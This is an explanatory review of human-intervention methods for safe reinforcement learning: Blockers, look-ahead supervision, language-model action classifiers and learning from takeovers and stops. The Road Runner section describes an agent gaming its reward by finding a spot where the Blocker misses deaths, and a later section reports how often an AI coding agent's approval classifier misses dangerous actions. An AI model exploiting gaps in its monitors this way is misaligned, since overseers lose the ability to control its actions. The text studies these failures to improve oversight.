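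In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders explains the cycle with a car that learns not to run people over. Once it has learned this, all its new experience comes from trips where nobody gets hurt. Training on those trips gradually erases the lesson, and the car has to hit people again to relearn it. A Blocker avoids the cycle because it trains on a fixed log and then stops learning. The program it oversees may keep forgetting, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

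### How the Road Runner program got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird, and the player loses a life if the bird is caught. The bird can easily escape on Level 1. But a program can score more by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. Any death that the Blocker failed to recognise could therefore raise the program's score.

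The first Blocker seemed to work early in training, when deaths were rare apart from a few spikes. Those spikes coincided with low scores, so they weren't attempts to exploit the scoring. After 16 million frames, the program began to run along the very top of the screen to the right corner and wait there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised program. The bird looks different at the top of the screen, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is why the Blocker didn't recognise the danger.

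The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 frames of training data. After they retrained the network on the corrected labels, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A low miss rate on test data can be misleading when a program is learning to maximise reward, as this failure shows. Suppose a Blocker misses one in a thousand of the dangerous actions a program attempts early in training. If the program never changed its behaviour, a thousand attempts would lead to about one death. But if the missed action earns points, training makes it more frequent. Eventually the program attempts it in every game, and the Blocker misses nearly all the dangerous actions the program now takes, even though the Blocker's network hasn't changed.

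The program can do this without any concept of a Blocker. It only has to find a gap by chance once and receive a reward there. The penalties may even speed up the search, since they discourage every route to the death that earns reward except those the Blocker misses.

Pong was an easier test in this respect because its rule depends only on the height of the paddle, which leaves few gaps to find. The program that had learned to seek the forbidden zone had been rewarded for this in earlier training. Using it tested whether the Blocker could handle many attempts, but was a weaker test of what happens when a program is rewarded for every gap it finds.

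The twentyfold improvement also suggests that a few wrong labels can matter a great deal when dangerous examples are rare. The Pong log had 120 dangerous examples among about 20,000. If a supervisor overlooked 12 of them in a log like that, only 0.06% of the labels would be wrong, but the Blocker would be trained to treat a tenth of the dangerous examples as safe. Checking the labels can be quick, since the researchers looked for mistakes partly by finding frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the training label. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from correcting the labels, because the researchers don't report a comparison with a network retrained on the old ones.

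### Dangers that a last-moment block can't prevent

All three catastrophes were locally avoidable, so the supervisors only had to recognise when one was imminent and didn't need to play well. A non-local catastrophe becomes inevitable earlier. For example, the car that needs 25 metres to stop will still crash if its accelerator is blocked one metre from the wall. A last-moment block works only if the unavoidable-failure set extends no more than one step beyond the failure set.

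A supervisor can deal with a non-local danger by blocking earlier, but must then estimate stopping distances, and the Blocker learns any errors in those estimates. The alternative is to learn a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A computer can use the model to simulate actions before the agent takes them.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used such a model mainly to save data. They first trained it on 50 episodes of random movement in small grid worlds. For the next 150 episodes, a planner generated random action sequences, predicted their rewards with the model, and carried out the first action of the best sequence. Successful runs then served as examples for an ordinary learning program, which trained for another 1,000 episodes.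 A human blocked dangerous actions for up to the first 1,000 steps, and a Blocker did so afterwards.

The researchers counted catastrophes in two worlds, one with squares of fire and one with an island surrounded by water.

| Method | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learning with a Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner, then learning, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
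| Planner, then learning, with a Blocker | 7 | 22 |

Planning and blocking both helped, and together they cut catastrophes by 96% in the fire world and 88% in the water world. Blocking helped ordinary learning much less on the island, where catastrophes fell by 16%.

Planning also produced a better log for training the Blocker. After 1,000 supervised steps on the island, the Blocker trained on the planner's log caught every dangerous action in its test set, and 81% of its blocks were correct. The Blocker trained on the ordinary program's log caught 96%, and 70% of its blocks were correct. The share of dangerous actions caught can be misleading by itself, because a Blocker can raise it by blocking more actions of every kind. After 500 steps, the ordinary program's Blocker caught 98%, but the reported figures imply that it also blocked roughly four in five safe actions.

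There were 22 catastrophes even under the better Blocker's supervision, although it missed nothing in the test set after 1,000 steps. Prakash and colleagues deliberately used these imperfect Blockers to make differences between the methods visible. They also note that a Blocker can fail in states that the program has never encountered.

The dangers in these worlds were still local, because the program could always avoid the fire or water by choosing a different next square. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a learned model for foresight. In their system, MBHI, the human only labels the obstacle itself as unsafe and doesn't have to judge how early to brake. Before each action, MBHI simulates the next $C$ steps of the program's present policy in several learned models, and four Blockers score each simulated step. The danger of carrying on is the highest average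 score along the way:

$$p=\max_{1\le k\le C}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\;B_i\big(s^{j}_{k-1},a^{j}_{k-1},s^{j}_{k}\big)$$

$B_i$ is the output of Blocker $i$, and $s^j_k$ is the state that model $j$ predicts after $k$ steps. If $p$ exceeds the threshold, a planner takes over and searches for actions that avoid the obstacle while still making progress. The human defines the failure set, and the learned model determines how far ahead of it to intervene. MBHI intervenes only if the current policy would lead to failure, so it can treat the same state differently at different stages of training.

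Xu and colleagues tested this with two versions of a puck that has to reach a target without touching an obstacle. The puck's top speed was 0.025 units per step. In one version, it could stop in a single step, so looking one step ahead was enough. In the other, it could slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needed about 0.16 units to stop from top speed. Looking ten steps ahead covers 0.25 units at that speed, which is enough to spot the obstacle in time.

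The researchers compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that used the same Blocker and planner for replacement actions but had no look-ahead. This version of HIRL handled the puck that could stop at once but failed in the other four tasks, which involved the slow-braking puck, a robot arm and a four-legged robot in two settings. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either puck and fewer than HIRL in the harder tasks. MBHI also had a graded penalty and explored differently, so the look-ahead may not explain the whole difference. Human supervision lasted about three hours for the pucks and the arm and five for the four-legged robot.

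The researchers had to choose the look-ahead length for each task, which requires some idea of the stopping distance. Once the look-ahead was long enough, extending it made little difference. Errors in the learned model are harder to rule out. MBHI rewards the program for exploring where the models disagree, but reduces this reward near danger. This is sensible for safety, but gives the models less data where their predictions matter most.

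### Blockers built from vision and language models

A network trained from scratch learns what is dangerous only from its log. Modern vision and language models already contain a lot of general knowledge about danger, so they might need far fewer labels. Researchers have tried training these models on people's decisions, following the approach of Saunders and colleagues, and have also tried giving them written rules instead.

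Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 400 runs in which 20 people worked with an AI agent on websites (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). The researchers trained Gemma 27B, an open model that reads text and images, to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The test set contained 251 steps and 37 interventions. The reported rates imply that the model flagged 16 steps, eight of them correctly, and missed 29 interventions. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as that of a rule that never predicts an intervention.

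Without special training, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 21 of the 37 when it had two examples and could reason first, but most of its alarms were false. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The task was also harder than recognising danger, because users stepped in to express preferences or get past awkward web pages as well as to correct mistakes. The trained models were still useful for deciding when to consult the user, as Guo and colleagues intended. On average, 16 people rated an agent with this ability 36.8% higher than the earlier version.

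Predicting permissions seems to be easier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people whether an agent could share particular personal data in hypothetical situations. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it allowed 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only the 26% of requests where it was most confident, which would leave the person to decide the rest. A Blocker that can ask for help doesn't need a single threshold between safe and dangerous. Pooling labels from different people would work worst for sensitive items such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, where people disagreed most and mistakes are most serious.

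*HazardArena* (2026) tests whether general models can judge a robot's actions from instructions alone. Given an image and a description of the planned action, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped 87% of unsafe actions and 15% of safe ones. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger and newer model, stopped 83% and 14%. Without the description, the smaller model stopped every action and the larger one stopped only 24% of the unsafe ones. The larger model flagged a metal utensil near a power socket as dangerous, but classed throwing away valuables as harmless and allowed it. General knowledge seems to cover common physical hazards better than harms that depend on what the owner cares about.

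Labels can also come from hindsight. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a classifier for coding agents using evidence about how a run continued after each decision. The classifier can allow an action, send the agent back with advice, or pause and ask a human. The goal is to improve task completion, so the classifier lets some mistakes pass. Hindsight avoids the errors of an inattentive supervisor, but it requires letting bad actions run, which isn't acceptable when the result could be catastrophic.

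Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model with written rules that approves the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both checks, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Saunders and colleagues made the opposite choice, accepting false alarms to avoid misses.

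Two features of the design make it harder for an agent to find gaps. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The system also stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. The Road Runner program, by contrast, had 16 million frames to find its corner.

Imitating users would have been a poor alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. According to the website Hyrax, the testers blocked a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A Blocker that copied them perfectly would let most dangerous commands through. Written rules have gaps too. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto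 Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because some were file edits that the classifier never checks.

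## Turning the timing of interventions into limits on a value function

A Blocker needs a label for every action, but a supervisor who only occasionally takes the wheel doesn't provide any. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) inferred labels from the timing of the takeovers. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), fits a score function that must stay below a limit while the supervisor lets the car drive and rise above it just before a takeover.

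EIL aims for driving that is good enough rather than optimal. A car can get round a corner in many acceptable ways, and most supervisors won't object to one just because they would have chosen another. Spencer and colleagues therefore assume that the supervisor has a fixed set $\mathcal G$ of good-enough state-action pairs. The supervisor leaves the car alone while it stays in $\mathcal G$, takes over as soon as it exits, and steers it back. If this assumption is accurate, every second of uninterrupted driving is evidence about how far $\mathcal G$ extends, and collecting that evidence requires only the supervisor's attention.

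### From one drive to three inequalities

Suppose a car drives for 50 steps, and the supervisor then takes over for 20. EIL divides this drive into three segments and turns each into an inequality on a score $Q(s,a)$. Unlike in the value functions described earlier, a high score means a bad action, so the car always picks the action with the lowest score.

| Segment | Steps | Inequality | Hinge loss |
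|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | 1–35 | $Q(s,a)\le B$ | $\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-B)$ |
| Bad | 36–50 | $Q(s,a)>B$ | $\max(0,\,B-Q(s,a))$ |
| Corrective | 51–70 | $Q(s,a)<Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'))$ |

The limit $B$ can be any number, because the whole score can shift with it. Spencer and colleagues set $B$ to 0. The engineer chooses the length of the bad segment. A drive without a takeover counts as good enough throughout.

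A hinge loss is zero when its inequality holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. Simply counting violations would give a training algorithm nothing to work with, since a small change in the score usually leaves the count the same. The combined objective adds up the losses over all the logged steps:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{\text{good}}\max(0,Q_\theta-B)\;+\;\sum_{\text{bad}}\max(0,B-Q_\theta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{corrective}}\sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')\big)$$

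Here $\theta$ denotes the score's adjustable weights, and $\lambda$ is a fixed number that sets how much copying the supervisor matters compared with respecting the limit. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier of a CMDP. If it is very large or very small, training effectively ignores one of the two sources of evidence. Spencer and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$.

### An update by hand

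Take a score with two invented features. The first, $x$, is how close a planned path comes to a wall, and the second, $z$, is how sharply it turns, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$Q_\theta=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2z$$

The starting weights are $(-0.5,\,0,\,1)$, which penalize sharp turns and leave walls out, and the other settings are $B=0$ and $\lambda=1$. The log contains a good step down the middle of a corridor, a bad step drifting towards the wall, and a corrective step in which the supervisor swerved away instead of carrying straight on.

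The good step already satisfies its inequality. The bad step scores −0.4, which is too low, so the update raises its score by adding its features $(1,\,0.8,\,0.1)$ to the weights. The swerve scores 0.1 and driving straight on scores −0.5, which is the wrong way round. To reverse this, the update adds the features of driving straight on minus those of the swerve, $(1,0.9,0)-(1,0.4,0.6)=(0,\,0.5,\,-0.6)$. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are

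$$(-0.5,0,1)+0.5\,\big[(1,0.8,0.1)+(0,0.5,-0.6)\big]=(0,\;0.65,\;0.75)$$

| Action | $x$ | $z$ | Score at the start | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the corridor (good) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.205 | −0.3 |
| Drift towards the wall (bad) | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.595 | 0.18 |
| Supervisor's swerve | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Straight on instead | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.585 | 0.22 |
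| **Total loss** | | | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The first update raises the score for walls, but it also pushes the good step above the limit. If that step were not in the log, nothing would correct this error. The second update lowers the good step's score and makes the swerve score lower than driving straight on. All three inequalities then hold.

The swerve is still slightly above the limit, at 0.06. EIL allows this because a corrective action only has to be better than the other actions in the same state, and all of them may be poor by the time the supervisor takes over.

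### Retraining on everything

When the weights change, the car drives differently and gets into situations that the log doesn't cover, so EIL collects new drives in a loop. The car drives with its current weights, the algorithm cuts up the drive and adds it to all the earlier ones, and training starts again on the whole collection. The loop comes from DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced and tried on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. DAgger needs an expert to give the right action in every state the learner visits, whereas EIL needs only the takeovers.

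The guarantee for EIL also comes from DAgger. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the average loss of weights $\theta$ on the situations in round $i$, when the car drove with weights $\theta_i$. After $N$ rounds, let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average loss that any single set of weights could have had on all the rounds. The regret $\gamma_N$ is how much worse the car actually did:

$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\theta_i)-\varepsilon_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\theta)$$

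The best of the $N$ policies can't be worse than their average, which is $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. At least one of them therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\theta}\big[\ell(s,a,\theta)\big]\le\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

where $d_\theta$ is the distribution of situations that the car meets when it drives with those same weights. If the best fixed weights have an average loss of 0.02 and the regret has fallen to 0.01, some policy in the series has a loss of at most 0.03 on its own driving. This is more than ordinary imitation can promise, because a car trained on an expert's drives may do well in the expert's situations and badly in its own.

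The bound limits the loss, not the number of crashes, and a car that can't tell one action from another can satisfy it with zero loss. If every weight is zero, every action scores exactly 0, which equals $B$. All three hinge losses are then zero, even though a bad step that scores exactly $B$ violates its inequality. The standard remedy is a margin $m$, which requires good steps to score at most $B-m$, bad steps at least $B+m$, and corrective actions at least $m$ below the alternatives. The weights after the second update above would meet these requirements with $m=0.1$.

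A margin also affects the speed of learning. Regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ if the losses curve upwards everywhere, but hinge losses are made of straight lines. A penalty on large weights adds the needed curvature, but without a margin it would make the all-zero solution the unique best one.

The argument works for any loss, so it still works if the corrective segments are missing. The learner then only needs to know when the supervisor stopped the car, so an emergency stop button is enough in principle. In the example above, the car would learn that drifting towards the wall is bad but would have to discover how to swerve for itself.

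### Why copying corrections isn't enough

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) also lets a human take over at will, but it trains the car only on what the human does while in control. It uses the timing of takeovers just to assess the finished policy. The learner is a group of neural networks, and the method records how much they disagree at each takeover. The average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a threshold above which the policy is likely to drive badly.

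Spencer and colleagues show with a small counterexample what HG-DAgger can miss. At a junction, turning left leads into an alley and turning right leads to an open road. Whenever the car enters the alley, the supervisor takes over and steers left to get out. HG-DAgger learns to copy this perfectly, so its loss is zero. But it has no data from the junction, because the car was driving itself there, so it may keep turning into the alley forever. EIL marks the turn into the alley as bad if the bad segment reaches back that far.

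### A small car with one supervisor

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At every step, the car chose among 64 short paths, each 15 steps or about 3 metres long. Each path's score was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as its curvature and its distance from the nearest obstacle. The researchers marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 to match the path length, because a car that gets into trouble has usually been planning paths into it for about that long.

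In simulation, EIL needed less expert data and less data overall than the other methods. The researchers then trained the real car to take a right turn with a human supervisor, and compared EIL with HG-DAgger and behavioural cloning, which imitates complete human drives.

| Method | Expert samples until consistently collision-free | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
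| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Behavioural cloning | Not reached after 1,680 | Not reached after 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Jerkiness measures how abruptly the steering angle changes. The last two columns describe the policies after all 24 rounds of training. EIL's driving was 38% less jerky than HG-DAgger's and close to the human's. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger trained mostly on emergency manoeuvres, so it weaved even when nothing was wrong. EIL had also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not intervene.

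On the real car, learning from non-intervention improved the style of driving but didn't make the car safe sooner. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving and with 28% fewer expert samples, and it stayed slightly further from obstacles. Spencer and colleagues write that these results support their finding from simulation, but the sample counts suggest the opposite. The test used one corner and one human supervisor, so neither difference is very secure.

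### Eager, passive and inconsistent supervisors

The simulated supervisor took over whenever its score for the car's action exceeded a threshold, which the researchers could change to make the supervisor stricter or more relaxed. A very strict supervisor had to supply more samples and left the car few chances to make mistakes and learn from them. In the extreme, the supervisor would drive all the time and EIL would become behavioural cloning. A very relaxed supervisor hardly ever took over, so the car received few corrections or demonstrations. An intermediate threshold worked best.

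In the real-car experiment, the supervisor had trained to intervene at about the same estimated time before a collision wherever the car was. This consistency is important. Spencer and colleagues' longer 2021 paper added a test on a simple racing game with a neural network as the supervisor. The network often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, and EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving.

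The hinge losses show why more data doesn't help in this case. Suppose two situations have identical features, and the supervisor lets one pass and takes over in the other. The two losses add up to

$$\max(0,Q-B)+\max(0,B-Q)=|Q-B|$$

which is lowest at $Q=B$, where the score gives no verdict. With a margin and many such cases, the score follows whichever label is more common. Either way, the car can't learn a distinction that its features don't capture.

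A fixed good-enough region also doesn't account for what happened earlier. If people react to recent progress, as *Q-OIL* found, the same state and action may be acceptable after a good stretch and unacceptable after a long delay. Korkmaz and Bıyık object that methods that learn from non-intervention don't model why the supervisor chose not to step in. EIL gives the same label to steps the supervisor approved and steps the supervisor didn't notice.

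### Late takeovers

EIL assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region. Kelly and colleagues make a similar assumption and warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human can't recognise and react to danger quickly. A delay harms EIL more, because EIL mislabels the steps where the mistake began, while HG-DAgger discards them.

Zhu and colleagues tested both methods and their own, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), on the late human takeovers described earlier. The figures are the share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of the road.

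| Simulated road | EIL | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 30% | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 44% | 45% | 40% |

On the highway, EIL drove the fastest and always crashed, after about a quarter of the distance HG-DAgger covered. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an overly optimistic score, since late takeovers leave many dangerous steps labeled as good. On the other two roads, EIL was about as good as HG-DAgger or slightly better, so late takeovers don't always make EIL perform badly.

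LfDI avoids labelling individual steps. It compares whole stretches of driving, using the threshold rule and the expert's ratings described earlier. A stretch that ended in a takeover must have a higher total cost than one that passed without a takeover under the same or a lower threshold. LfDI fits a cost $c(s,a)$ to many such pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

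$$P(\text{stretch } i \text{ is worse than } j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the sum of the costs in stretch $i$. For example, totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Since only the totals matter, the algorithm can work out from many overlapping stretches which steps made the totals high.

Besides using the comparisons, LfDI adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost to match the size of the noise, so the cost roughly measures distance from expert driving. On the highway, 99% of drives failed with the comparisons alone, 84% with the noise training alone, and 34% with both.

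### How far back to assign blame

The length of the bad segment is a guess about when things started to go wrong, so a fixed length can be too long for some takeovers and too short for others. Suppose the braking car from earlier records ten steps a second and the supervisor takes over 45 metres from the wall. At 20 m/s, a 15-step segment covers 30 metres, so EIL marks everything between 75 and 45 metres as bad, even though the car can stop in 25 metres. If the supervisor was distracted and intervened two seconds after first seeing a reason to, things started to go wrong at 85 metres, and EIL wrongly marks the stretch from 85 to 75 metres as good.

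*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) also uses the 15 steps before a takeover, for a robot arm, but bases that number on the operator's reaction time of about two seconds. It treats those steps more cautiously than EIL, leaving them out of the training data instead of teaching the robot that they were bad. Treating them as normal robot behavior made the robot perform worse in both simulated tasks, so the moments before a takeover seem to contain more mistakes than the rest.

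When Zhu and colleagues applied EIL to delayed takeovers, they tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Treating everything outside the short window as good worked poorly, and so did treating everything inside the long one as bad. Their best version marked only the steps outside the long window as good and left steps inside the long window but outside the short one unlabeled. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) instead shifts the human's corrections back in time to make up for the delay.

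A takeover can also provide labels for the future that it prevented. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict where a simulated car would have gone without the takeover, and train it to prefer the human's action to its own in the next $L$ predicted states. They prove that the car's shortfall compared with the human is of order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}$$

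$\epsilon$ is the error left over from training. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the labelled states differ from those the car really visits, and falls as $L$ grows. $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how often the human would have acted differently in the predicted states, and rises with $L$. The best value of $L$ in their driving simulator was 4 steps, and much longer horizons made the car drive worse. A backward window presumably involves a similar trade-off, but Spencer and colleagues don't give an equivalent formula for choosing its length.

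Cai and colleagues also compared several methods with real human supervisors over 10,000 steps. Their own method reached a success rate of 76%, a method that gives extra weight to imitating takeovers reached 23%, and EIL reached 1%. The human had to control EIL's car 69% of the time, which leaves little good-enough driving to learn from. The method from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reached 46%, but it still assumes that the supervisor is always attentive and always acts well.

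This poor result and the highway one both come from researchers promoting a rival method, who may have put less effort into tuning EIL. The tasks were also harder. The small car chose from 64 ready-made paths using a few well-chosen features, while the car in Cai and colleagues' simulator had to turn 259 sensor readings directly into steering and acceleration. EIL's success on the small car is therefore weak evidence that it would work without features designed in advance.

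### A score is not a forecast

Spencer and colleagues call their score $Q$ because the car chooses actions by comparing $Q$ values. But an ordinary value function also satisfies a Bellman equation, which requires an action's value to equal its immediate reward or cost plus the discounted value of what follows. EIL doesn't require this, so a step's score depends on the scores of later steps only through the labels. If the car speeds up well before the window begins, EIL labels this as good even if it made the takeover inevitable. Pronovost and colleagues note that an action can draw no intervention and still lead to states where one is unavoidable. Safety critics, a later approach, use a Bellman equation to pass this information back to earlier actions.

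The size of the score has no fixed meaning either. In the worked example, the drift towards the wall ended with a score of 0.18, but this isn't an 18% chance of a crash or a takeover. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 1.8, yet the three inequalities still hold and the car chooses the same actions. An engineer could use the limit $B$ to reject actions, but couldn't set it to allow, say, one takeover in a thousand trips.

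## Inferring a cost function from stops

The score in Expert Intervention Learning ranks actions, but its size has no fixed meaning, so a planner can't add it up along a route and compare the total with a limit. A planner can do this with a cost function $c(s,a)$. Poletti and colleagues infer one from emergency stops. They assume that a supervisor imagines where the machine is heading, adds up the danger along the way, and is more likely to stop it if the total is large. The learner then finds the costs that best explain the stops.

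### The probability of a stop

The supervisor stops the machine in state $s$ with probability

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the machine's policy, or what the supervisor believes it to be. The discount $\beta$ sets how far ahead the supervisor looks, and it can differ from the task's discount $\gamma$. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) calls the factor $\alpha$ the supervisor's "worriedness".

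Suppose a robot is five steps from a hazard with a cost of 1, everything else costs nothing, and $\alpha=1$. A supervisor with $\beta=0.8$ counts the hazard as $0.8^5=0.33$ and stops the robot with probability $1-e^{-0.33}=0.28$. With $\beta=0.97$, the hazard counts as 0.86 and the probability rises to 0.58. The supervisor decides again at every step, so the difference grows over a long approach. If many robots head straight for the hazard from far away, the first supervisor will have stopped half of them by the time they are about nine steps away, and the second by the time they are about 127 steps away.

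To generalise from a limited log, the learner assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of features, $c(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and infers only the weights $w$. The features come from the last hidden layer of a neural network that the robot had already trained to predict its reward. If $V_i(w)$ is the expected discounted cost at the $i$-th logged state, the likelihood of the log is

$$L(w)=\prod_{\text{stopped}}\big(1-e^{-\alpha V_i(w)}\big)\prod_{\text{not stopped}}e^{-\alpha V_i(w)}$$

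Fitting to stops alone would raise the estimated costs without limit, because a higher cost always makes a stop more probable. Including the runs that nobody stopped lowers the estimates. If 100 robots reach the point five steps from the hazard and the supervisor with $\beta=0.8$ stops 28 of them there, the likelihood is highest at a cost of $-\ln(0.72)/0.33\approx 1$, which is the true value.

Poletti and colleagues combine the likelihood with a prior that favours small costs and draw samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In its simplest form, it proposes a small random change to the weights and compares the product of the prior and the likelihood before and after. It accepts every change that raises this product, and accepts a change that halves it with probability one half. In the long run it visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability given the log, so the learner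 gets a range of plausible cost functions as well as a best guess.

### Caution that looks like danger

The formula contains $\alpha$ and $c$ only as a product. A supervisor who is twice as worried about a hazard half as dangerous produces the same stops, so no amount of data can separate $\alpha$ from $c$. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 sets the scale by convention, and the inferred cost is then the true cost multiplied by that supervisor's actual $\alpha$.

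A wrong assumption about the discount causes a less obvious error. Suppose the learner assumes $\beta=0.8$ but the supervisor's true value is 0.97. If the supervisor stops 58 of 100 robots five steps from the hazard, the learner infers a cost of about 2.6 instead of 1. Data from other distances would expose the error, since ten steps away the supervisor stops 52% of robots but the learner's model predicts 25%.

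But the learner can also repair the fit by adding costs to the states leading up to the hazard. If it keeps a cost of 1 at the hazard and adds a cost of $0.17\times0.97^{\,n-1}$ to the state $n$ steps before it, the assumed discount of 0.8 reproduces the supervisor's stop probabilities at every distance. These added costs reflect only the supervisor's foresight, yet they mark states a hundred steps or more from the hazard as dangerous.

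Robots that approach the hazard and then turn away can expose this mistake. A far-sighted supervisor who knows that a robot will turn has no reason to stop it, but would still stop it if the zone itself were dangerous. This is a good reason to log the policy along with the state, as Poletti and colleagues do. Logging the policy only helps if the supervisor knows it too, because a supervisor who can't tell which robots will turn will stop some of them anyway, and the danger zone will remain in the learned cost.

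### A simulated robot and 100 volunteers

Poletti and colleagues tested the method in OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot moved on a plane with one goal and five fixed hazards. It first trained for 500 epochs to reach the goal as fast as possible, without learning to avoid the hazards. A simulated supervisor then gave it ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds.

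The robot had fewer violations and about five times the reward of the best robot without feedback, even though one of those had trained for 5,500 epochs. Caution increased the reward, probably because touching a hazard reset the environment and the other robots lost a lot of time to collisions. The simulated supervisor followed the stop formula exactly, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.8$, so the experiment shows that the inference works when the formula is right. It does not test the confusions that arise when the supervisor differs from the learner's assumptions.

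A survey of 100 volunteers tested the formula itself. Each volunteer watched nine videos of a robot without safety training, which hit at most one hazard per video, and indicated whether they would stop the robot and at which time step. Poletti and colleagues then computed when the formula would stop the robot for $\beta$ values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. In three of the four episodes they plot, the median human stop was very close to the formula's stop for at least one of these values. In the second episode, none of the four values matched.

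This test is lenient because it lets the best $\beta$ vary between episodes, although a supervisor's foresight presumably doesn't depend on where the robot starts. A median can also match when individuals differ widely. The volunteers' stops served only to check the formula, not to train a robot, so we don't yet know whether costs inferred from real people's stops would be accurate enough to use.

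### Subtracting the cost instead of limiting it

Once the learner has an estimate $\hat c$, it searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\hat c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Unlike a CMDP, this method sets no limit $d$ on the cost. The inferred cost is a penalty with a fixed weight of 1, so rescaling the rewards can change the best policy, as it can with hand-picked penalties. The cost's units come from the probability of a stop and are unrelated to the reward's units. A hazard with an immediate cost of 3 makes the supervisor stop the robot 95% of the time, yet the best policy drives through it if that gains 5 points of reward.

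The supervisor's worriedness, $\alpha$, also affects this trade-off. If the true $\alpha$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, all costs double and the robot gives up twice as much reward to avoid each hazard. A hard limit of zero on the total cost would remove this problem, since doubling zero gives zero. But it would also keep the robot out of the whole spurious danger zone from the previous example, whereas a penalty would only discourage it from entering.

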